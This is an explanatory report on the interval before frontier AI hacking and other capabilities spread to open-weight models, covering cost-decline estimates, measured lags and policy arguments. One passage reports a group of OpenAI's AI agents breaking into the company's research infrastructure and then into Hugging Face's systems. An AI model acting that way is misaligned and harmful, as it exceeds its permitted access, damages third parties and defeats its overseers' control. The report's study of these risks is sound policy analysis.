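# Using the period before frontier AI capabilities spread

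## The argument for acting early, and the terms it uses

New AI capabilities usually appear first in models built by a few well-funded companies, then spread to many other developers months or years later. Researchers, officials and, more recently, the companies themselves have argued for using this interval to fix weaknesses, set security standards and build institutions, because a few developers are easier to influence than many.

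The plainest example is from 7 April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept the model from general release and gave access to selected companies and software maintainers so that they could repair their own systems. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that such abilities would spread before long and wrote that defending the world's computer systems might take years. The argument for acting early is a response to the mismatch between those two timescales.

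*The window* is the time between the first developer reaching a capability and that capability becoming available without the developer's restrictions. The *frontier* means the most capable models at a given time, and also the developers who make them. Training a model produces its *weights*, the numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through its own service. Anyone may download, run and change an *open-weight model*.

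Most of a developer's safeguards depend on control of the service, so they disappear when the weights become public. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, lists what the developer of a closed model can do about misuse: watch for it, ban users, improve the safeguards, or withdraw the model. The developer permanently loses these options once the weights are published. The effects of training a model to refuse harmful requests remain after publication, but people who hold the weights can often reverse them easily.

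Most of the evidence about the window so far comes from computer security, so this report uses three terms from that field. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, an *exploit* is a working way to use it, and a *patch* is a change that removes the flaw.

### The premises, and the evidence for each

The argument has five premises:

1. A few developers reach a dangerous capability before anyone else.
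2. The cost of that same capability then falls, until many others have it.
3. While few have it, governments can persuade or regulate them, and they can help defenders.
4. Protections take a long time to build.
5. Some protections keep working after the capability has spread.

If all five hold, work done during the window is worth more than the same work done later. The evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

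A few developers are likely to reach dangerous capabilities first, because those who spend most on computing power tend to have the best-performing models, and dangerous capabilities probably require high performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) made this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, and noted an exception that matters for biology. AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein structures, needed about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, a general language model of the same year. A dangerous specialised tool could therefore appear first at a fairly small laboratory, where nobody is looking for it.

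Hacking has followed the general rule. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared the new model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but outside testers also found an advance. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* judged the model a step up over earlier frontier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, called it a major advance in writing exploits. But Anthropic was not alone for long, as AISI saw one of the largest jumps in its records in a second closed model, GPT-5.5, the same month.

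Carlini and colleagues also reported that nobody had explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Every developer is pursuing those improvements, so other developers' models will probably acquire the skill too, whether or not those developers intend it.

They should also acquire it more cheaply, as chips and training methods improve. AISI's July tests put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests. The open-weight models also cost less to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, the older closed model that it roughly matched. AISI cautioned that the open-weight models had caught up with closed models from before April's jump, and that their progress up to then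 could not show how soon they would repeat it.

The window can close long before the typical attacker could afford to train a comparable model. It closes when one developer that can afford the training publishes its model's weights, or when someone steals them. Falling training costs matter mainly because they increase the number of developers who might publish.

While there are few developers, a government has few parties to persuade, inspect or bind by law. Pilz and colleagues thought that overseeing the biggest spenders could address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They added that an agreed pause in development would probably work only while few developers had the capability in question. Events in 2026 are better evidence that developers are willing to help than that any government can compel them. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,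 wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the company began earlier in the year to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. In September the company promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

This argument assumes that the first developers can control what they have built. A capability is easier to monitor when only a few companies have it, but it can still do damage. Brockman was writing after a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the company's own research infrastructure and then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He conceded that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world hacking ability.

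Some security specialists think restricting access wastes the period before frontier capabilities spread. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, pointed out that defenders far outnumber attackers and own the software under attack, so withholding the best tools holds back the larger side. In his account, attackers have little use for closed models because dedicated teams would monitor and block them. They can instead take an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier, remove its safety training and tune it for attack. Saxe would offer frontier capabilities widely through closed services, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

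This is a serious objection to keeping the circle of defenders small, and it gets stronger as the lag shrinks. But it probably understated how much restriction still helped in the summer of 2026. On narrow tasks, the best open-weight model in AISI's July tests performed like Opus 4.6, which almost never produced a working exploit in the Firefox trial. Saxe also disagrees only about who should have the tools. He too wants defenders to adopt them before attackers do.

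One premise of the argument is that protection is slow. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. That figure slightly overstates the problem, because the search had been running for only weeks. But a better model does not by itself remove the causes of delay. People had to check each serious report before sending it, maintainers then had to write and release a fix, and users must then install it.

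Six months later the strain was visible. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, known as "Black October", and cited press reports of overstretched emergency responders. He saw the strain as a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs, and expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. If he is right, repairs take longer than a window of 4 to 7 months, so starting early reduces the damage but doesn't prevent all of it.

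A patch is the simplest example of a protection that outlasts the window, because once installed it works against every attacker, however many of them have capable models. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to come out ahead more generally in the long run, after a difficult transition. Their precedent was the fuzzer, a tool that bombards a program with random inputs until it crashes. Security experts once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. One favourable precedent, offered by a company with a product to deploy, is weak evidence for a forecast about all of computer security. Pilz and colleagues were less sure that the pattern would hold in other fields, because a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had designed.

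### Policies for the frontier and policies for a fixed capability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner drew a distinction that explains why falling costs weaken some policies but not others. A policy with a *frontier target* concerns whatever models are most advanced at the time. For instance, a government might want to know how fast the leading developers are approaching human-level AI. A policy with a *fixed-capability target* concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. That level stays the same as the frontier advances.

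Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and that the cost halves every year. A rule for all projects costing $100 million or more covers the first developer, but a year later it misses everyone who repeats the work for $50 million. The government can lower the threshold to keep up, but after seven years it would be below $1 million, and officials would be inspecting many firms and university departments that have done nothing alarming. A rule for each year's most expensive projects avoids this problem. Training the best model has kept getting more expensive, so the projects the rule covers remain few and easy to spot.

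Toner illustrated the problem by imagining a world in which the amount and enrichment of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. At first, inspectors could monitor large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, but Toner wrote that in AI, something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

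The same policy can work for one kind of target and fail for the other. Export controls on advanced chips cannot stop somebody from putting eight of them in a basement, but they can plausibly limit how many parties assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier cluster may contain.

One reply is that the frontier still matters most, because defenders with the newest models can beat attackers with older ones. Toner accepted this in part and treated it as one piece of a larger effort. Superior models protect only those who use them. A hospital running unpatched software is exposed to last year's attack methods no matter how good this year's defensive model is. Once the hospital installs the patch, the same attacking model can do less harm. Toner wanted governments to use the window to make changes like this, which reduce the harm a given capability can do, as an alternative to trying to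 contain dangerous models indefinitely.

She called the interval an *adaptation buffer*, and she started it earlier than the window defined above, at the point when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. It can therefore be lengthened either by delaying the spread a little or by forecasting the capability sooner. In April 2025 she thought the buffer had already opened for models that help novices make known pathogens.

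Toner acknowledged that the buffer might be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also limited the argument to people misusing AI, and was much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### How the idea developed

The underlying theory predates the current generation of models. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asked what would happen if AI systems could learn as much from less data, and found two effects. Under the *access effect*, more parties can reach any given level of performance. Under the *performance effect*, each party can build a better system with the data it has, including the parties with the most data. They warned against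 assuming that wider access must mean more harm, since programmers can also use a tool that finds vulnerabilities to fix them before release. The outcome would depend on the balance between attack and defence in each field, and on how quickly people adopted the defences. They also noted that governments have different options in a concentrated industry than in a dispersed one, but did not yet describe the concentrated phase as a period to exploit.

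Pilz and colleagues took that step three years later. They replaced data with money spent on computing power and followed one hypothetical capability as it spread from a large investor to a mid-sized company and finally to an individual. They called the time between a capability's discovery and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors a "critical period". They wanted governments to use this period to have leading developers share information about their models and evaluate the risks of proliferation. In 2025, Toner proposed a broader programme of work, much of which needs no AI, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment.

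In 2026 the argument became more specific about timing. AISI's July estimate put the window at a matter of months, at least for hacking. In an August essay, Brockman told companies that the "defender's window" was open now. OpenAI's open letter of 27 August, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, had the same message. Sabin (2026), in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, reported that Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations had joined OpenAI in backing it. Several of these companies sell the tools they were urging others to adopt, but AISI, which sells nothing, had already concluded that time was short.

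The letter asked governments for money, coordination and wider access to defensive AI. By October the request had grown. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require developers, the services that host models, and the organisations and people who use them to secure the systems they control. It described the window as a brief period in which defenders have a real but possibly temporary advantage.

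## Why a capability gets cheaper while the leaders stay ahead

A given capability gets cheaper to reproduce every year, so others would eventually be able to train a model with the same ability even if no developer published its weights or had them stolen. But the falling cost also lets the biggest spenders build better models than before. Pilz and colleagues derived both results from two short equations.

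### Money, computation and performance

A developer first turns money into computation. If *i* is the sum invested, in dollars, and *b* is the number of operations it buys, then

b = f_h(i)

where f_h describes how much computation the hardware of the day gives for the money. The developer then turns computation into performance, *p*, by training a model:

p = f_a(b)

Here f_a describes how efficient the training methods are. Putting the two together gives performance as a function of money:

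p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance in this framework is a direct measurement, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word in unseen text. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. Performance tends to rise smoothly with computation, while a capability can appear abruptly once performance is high enough.

Both functions improve with time. The computation available per dollar of AI hardware doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a factor of 1.4 a year, and better training methods produce better performance from the same amount of computation. The two effects that Tucker and colleagues described for data therefore also apply to money. A developer that spends the same amount every year gets a better model every year (the performance effect), and the performance that $10 million bought last year costs less than $10 million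 this year (the access effect). For example, training an image recognition system to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

In Pilz and colleagues' example, a large investor reaches "Capability X" after one round of such improvements, a mid-sized company after two and an individual after three. The larger developers also advance in the meantime. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a plain-language summary by Heim and Pilz, adds a more dangerous Capability Y, which the large investor reaches just as the mid-sized company reaches X.

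This explanation assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from improvements, and that they use only models they trained themselves. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computation to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. It also published the methods behind GPT-2 but almost nothing about those behind GPT-4. The third assumption understates how quickly others catch up, because they may be able to download, imitate or steal a model they could not have afforded to train.

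### How fast the cost falls

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper places 179 models on a single scale of capability, using results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests). It then examines three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe, so differences between them should show the effect of extra computation alone. The paper attributes any progress at the frontier that extra computation could not explain to better algorithms.

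The estimate's main weakness is that it relies on few model families. The original Llama models implied a fivefold annual decline, Llama 2 a fourfold decline and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold decline. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. With statistical error included, their estimate ranged from no decline to a fiftyfold decline per year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four earlier estimates and got a lower rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight falls on the cost of running models, so the rate covers more than training. Among the training estimates, one for language models is 2.7-fold a year and one for image recognition is 2.5-fold. Another training estimate is only 1.1-fold, because it leaves out every improvement whose benefit depends on the size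 of the training run.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale, so small developers benefit less from them. The changes were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) described a similar pattern. Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced computation by a factor of 3.5 on a small test model, while improvements that need scale can reduce it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more.

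If so, average rates overstate how quickly costs fall for an individual or a university group, though they may be about right for a well-funded follower. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. Josephson noted that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at scale.

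Running a model is a separate expense, which has also fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, where competition should keep prices close to cost, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. After these adjustments, the cost still fell about threefold a year.

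Other price series show very different rates of decline. According to Tadepalli, one set of estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Gundlach and colleagues thought such figures were too high, partly because they track the price per token (a fragment of a word), and newer models use many more tokens to answer a question. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reported that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 three years later. That is only about fourfold a year, but it doesn't account for improvements in the models.

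How fast the cost falls also depends on how hard the task is. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving scores in the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. A dangerous capability new at the frontier is presumably more like the high scores, so the cost of running it may fall faster than average.

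A reasonable central guess is that the dollar cost of training to a given capability falls fourfold to eightfold a year. This combines a three- to sixfold gain from algorithms with a 1.4-fold gain from hardware. The published ranges are much wider.

### How long a follower takes to catch up

Suppose a capability costs *C* when the first developer reaches it, and the cost falls by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years it costs C / g^t. A follower who can spend *B* can afford it once C / g^t = B, which gives

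t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

If a capability first costs $100 million and its cost then falls threefold a year, a follower with $1 million waits 4.2 years to afford it. If the cost falls tenfold a year, a follower with $20 million waits about eight months.

| Follower's budget, as a share of the first developer's cost | Cost falls 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 18 months | 11 months | 8 months |
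| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 4.0 years |

Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, a very small budget adds less delay than one might expect. A developer with $10,000 waits only twice as long as one with $1 million. The wait also depends heavily on how fast costs decline, which is the quantity researchers know least well. If we combine Ho and colleagues' range for algorithms with 1.4-fold hardware progress, the follower with a fifth of the money could wait anywhere from four and a half months to nearly five years, so nobody can predict the length of the next window from cost trends alone.

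AISI's measured lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking is shorter than any figure in the table. One reason may be that the main followers have more than a fifth of the leaders' money. A follower that spent half as much as the leaders would match that lag if costs fell only about three- to eightfold a year. Followers' budgets also grow, which shortens the wait. If a follower's budget rises by a factor *s* each year, the denominator of the formula becomes ln(g × s), so a developer who starts with a hundredth of the cost and doubles its spending every year waits 2.6 years instead of 4.2.

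The cost *C* is also hard to determine. The first developer pays for a general model and often for failed experiments, whereas a follower knows that the capability is possible and may need only that capability. Methods leak, and employees who change companies take their knowledge with them. A follower that spends less on training can partly compensate by running its model longer on each task.

The formula also applies only if the follower does its own training. The wait can be much shorter if a developer releases its model's weights or a rival trains on the model's outputs. Barnett (2026) pointed out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Someone who obtains the finished model therefore avoids nearly all of the expense.

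Some factors slow the spread of a capability, including secret methods, limited access to chips, and improvements that help only large training runs. These obstacles probably matter most to small developers, who can avoid them if a larger follower publishes its model's weights.

### Whether influence over the leaders fades

Because of the performance effect, a few leaders have reached Capability Y by the time many developers have Capability X. Governments therefore still have the advantage of dealing with few developers when they focus on Y, and the same happens with each new capability.

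Gundlach and colleagues collected prices that show both effects in the same market. In November 2025, open-weight models offered most of the best value at low and middle prices on the science test, while the models with the fewest errors were mostly closed. The price of reaching any given score was falling, but the cost of running the best available model was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

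This can continue only if the leaders keep finding it worthwhile to spend more. Epoch AI argued that they would in an essay from early 2025, after DeepSeek's low training costs had drawn wide attention. When each dollar buys more performance, a bigger training run becomes a better investment, and spending on AI computation had already risen more than a thousandfold during years of rapid efficiency gains. The essay also described a precedent for the opposite outcome, in which spending on computers grew to about 1% of the American economy by 2000 and then shrank relative to it as the market filled up. Epoch AI thought demand for AI could grow much further because AI might replace human labour on a large scale.

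So a government that did too little about Capability X gets another chance with Y, and any inspectors it has trained or contacts it has made at the leading companies should still be useful. But rules for the developers of Y don't restrict the people who now have X. If X is enough to cause a disaster, one could happen even while the most advanced models remain in a few hands. Heim and Pilz therefore recommended both overseeing the leaders closely and preparing for dangerous capabilities to become widespread.

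Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, made the stronger objection that some older capabilities might be enough to produce newer ones. A model that can automate AI research could rapidly improve algorithms without another large training run, so Barnett counted such a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it could do no direct harm. Once many people had one, monitoring today's biggest spenders would no longer cover everyone at the frontier. Barnett cited estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and rated the effects of continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse.

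It is uncertain whether a small developer could overtake the leaders in this way. In Tadepalli's framework, automated researchers need chips to run on, so a developer with more chips can run more of them. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI research kept accelerating without additional hardware in 49% of runs, though Tadepalli warned against reading that figure as a probability. Even if research can accelerate this way, a large company using the same model could run many more copies of it than a small developer could. Barnett's objection is strongest if the leaders hold back for safety reasons and others do not.

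### Performance ceilings and "meek" models

A new window can open only if the leaders still have further capabilities to reach. Pilz and colleagues recognised that many uses of AI have a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that a larger budget improved them very little. The ceiling can also be practical. A voice-controlled device that only needs to understand a fixed set of commands gains nothing from recognising rare words. Near a ceiling, the performance effect weakens while the access effect continues, so the followers catch up.

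Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that something similar will happen to language models in general. A "meek" model is one whose developer has a small, fixed budget. The three MIT researchers started from an established regularity in training. A model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls as computation *K* grows:

L = A × K^(−α) + L₀

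L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. The exponent α is small, about 0.155, so each further reduction takes far more computation than the one before.

They then compared two developers who both start with $1,000. Hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8, for both of them. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, while the meek developer's budget stays at $1,000. The gap in loss after *t* years is

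A × [(1.4 × 2.8)^t × K₀]^(−α) − A × [(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.6)^t × K₀]^(−α)

where K₀ is the computation that $1,000 buys at the start. With their values the gap grows for a little over three years, to about 0.20. It is about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten the leader is spending more than $300 million on a training run, and the difference in loss is less than half what it was at the peak. The leader could not keep this up for twenty years, since the bill would by then be about the size of the world economy. That does not rescue the leader's advantage, because a leader who stops increasing its spending is easier to catch.

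After ten years in the same calculation, the meek developer has the performance that the leader reached after about five, and after twenty years it is about ten years behind. This delay grows even as the difference in loss shrinks, because the leader's later gains are so small. The delay is the more useful measure for someone counting on the window to install protections. If followers' budgets stayed fixed, that person would have more time with each new capability, but real followers have been increasing their budgets.

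Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argued for using the period when the leaders are far ahead, which they called a "governance window", but added that this period also lets a small group accumulate power.

Their evidence from actual models was mixed. The gap in benchmark scores between cheap models and the best available had narrowed considerably, but the gap between models of a fixed size and the best looked steady or even growing. The largest gap they found came in 2023 and 2024, whereas their equations put the turning point for models of that size around 2027.

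They were also unsure whether the argument would hold for newer training methods. A model that learns to predict human text can improve only until its predictions are as good as possible, but models that learn by trial and error, or from data that other models generate, can acquire skills that are not in human text. Competition is another exception, because a very small advantage can decide who wins.

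Recent progress gives some reason to take these exceptions seriously. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. According to figures that Tadepalli used, this length doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributed about 46% of the growth to better algorithms and the rest to more computation. On that split, the length would double only about every nine months for a developer whose computation never increased, compared with a little over four months at the frontier. This measure showed no sign of levelling off, and developers with more computation were increasing their lead.

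Members of the same MIT group narrowed their claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They proved that on any measure with an upper limit, the gap between a leader and a meek developer eventually disappears, provided both developers' effective computation keeps growing exponentially. Performance that keeps rising but cannot pass a limit must level off, and both developers approach the same value at different speeds. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap usually persists. It closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation.

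Whether a skill has an upper limit can depend on what the user wants from it. If a software engineer wants a model to complete hour-long tasks correctly, no model can score above 100%, so in the long run a cheap model will be almost as good as an expensive one. If another engineer wants a model to complete the longest task it can, the expensive model may stay ahead indefinitely, because task length has no obvious limit. Chess is an example of both. Any budget smartphone can now beat the world champion, but a stronger chess program can still beat a weaker one.

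Fogelson and colleagues applied the distinction to dangerous capabilities. Some are thresholds, such as reliably reproducing a known software flaw or guiding a novice through the main steps of making a weapon, and many small developers should eventually reach them. Others may have no upper limit, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit, the speed of the attack and the ability to adapt to an active defender. Even where small developers catch up, the gap widens first and may stay wide for a long time.

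A fixed dangerous capability eventually reaches small developers whether or not the leaders keep an advantage. The dispute over ceilings matters because a ceiling would affect the position of governments and defenders when that happens. If the leaders still have much better models, defenders can use those models against attackers with older ones, and governments still have a few companies whose decisions matter most. If the field has reached its ceiling, defenders have no better model and must rely on larger numbers of equally good models and on protections they have already built. Evidence up to late 2026 suggests that general AI development is far from such a ceiling, but particular dangerous tasks could reach one much sooner.

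## How far freely downloadable models trail the leaders

Cost trends give only a rough idea of when others will reach a capability. Test scores measure the lag more directly, at least for capabilities that already exist. A tester takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtracts the release dates. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared it with publicly available closed models on an index designed to track progress over time. The first closed model to reach its score was Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier.

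The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models on this index, and the lag had reached 93 days. A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than the average over time.

### Government tests of hacking ability

The July 2026 AISI study that put the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 called for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6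 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for hacking. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, so the 4-to-7-month range applies only to the best open-weight model.

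AISI gave the network result less weight because it had only a few network simulations. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

A network run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but repeated runs help only if the model sometimes gets past the step that usually stops it.

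The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model matches Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, but only GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, a lag of six months.

CAISI's results for Mythos Preview show how far the frontier had moved in April. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model earns up to 16 points per flaw, depending on how much control its exploit gains. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, GPT-5.5 earned 41% and Mythos Preview earned 57%. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, was four months behind by the usual measure, but on this test it scored little more than a third as much as Mythos Preview.

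Testers can sometimes assess a model before its developer publishes the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot was due to publish that model's weights. Such early tests can give defenders a little notice.

### General ability

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier in general ability by an average of three months. In May 2026 it estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January.

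These averages hide a lot of uncertainty about individual models. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 152 on its index, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. That range includes the central estimates for GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. That score alone is compatible with any lag from zero to more than eight months. The models probably share some of the error, which would make the comparison more reliable than this suggests, but a change from three months to four is still weak evidence of a trend.

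Raschka's longer series has no obvious trend either. On the day their weights came out, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the leaders, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it appeared on 1 December 2026, which put it about three months behind the best Chinese open-weight model.

The most recent estimate for hacking is longer, at 6 to 7 months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) based it on an index of cybersecurity tests. By then, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

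| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of leading models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
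| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

### Why the figures differ, and what they leave out

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on them. CAISI found a similar pattern in programming. GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 81% on a well-known public test, but they scored 42% and 78% on a private test that CAISI wrote. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as better at coding than Claude Opus 4.7, but on the private test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

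Easy tests can hide the lag. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on the graduate-level science questions that CAISI used, about the same as the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, because both were near the ceiling. A fixed set of tests therefore makes trailing models appear to catch up as the leaders approach the ceiling. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, allowed for this by scoring each model relative to the best result of its period. On that scale, the open-weight Llama 2 scored 40 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94 and GPT-4o scored 96.

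Measuring the lag by dates alone also makes a follower look closer than it is whenever the leader has just made a big advance. Suppose an open-weight model released in late August 2026 had scored 45% on ExploitBench. The first closed model to score that high was Mythos Preview, in April, so the lag would be under five months. An open-weight model that scored 57%, equaling Mythos Preview, would have the same lag.

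The usual method also starts measuring the lag too late. A developer may have a working model for months before the public hears of it, and Raschka acknowledged that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. His comparison does not count a model as publicly available if its developer offers it only to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The developer and any defenders it works with therefore have a longer window than the measured lag, while everyone else's window starts when the developer announces the capability.

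An open-weight model can improve after its release if someone trains it further. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from later training. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. It reported an ExploitBench score of 54%, compared with the 21% that CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2. The two organisations may have run the test differently, so the ratio is approximate, but the increase is large. Another well-funded group could have tried something similar with GLM-5.2's published weights. Tests of GLM-5.2 in July would not have shown how capable further training could make it by August.

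Test scores are also hard to translate into success against real targets. The simulated networks that AISI used had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Real attacks are harder in those respects, but easier in that a human attacker can choose a weak target and help the model when it gets stuck. In at least one experiment, ability carried over to real software. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to write working exploits for six recent releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each.

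Not everyone who can download a model can run it. CAISI needed data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. A criminal group can rent such chips, but a teenager with a gaming computer has to wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

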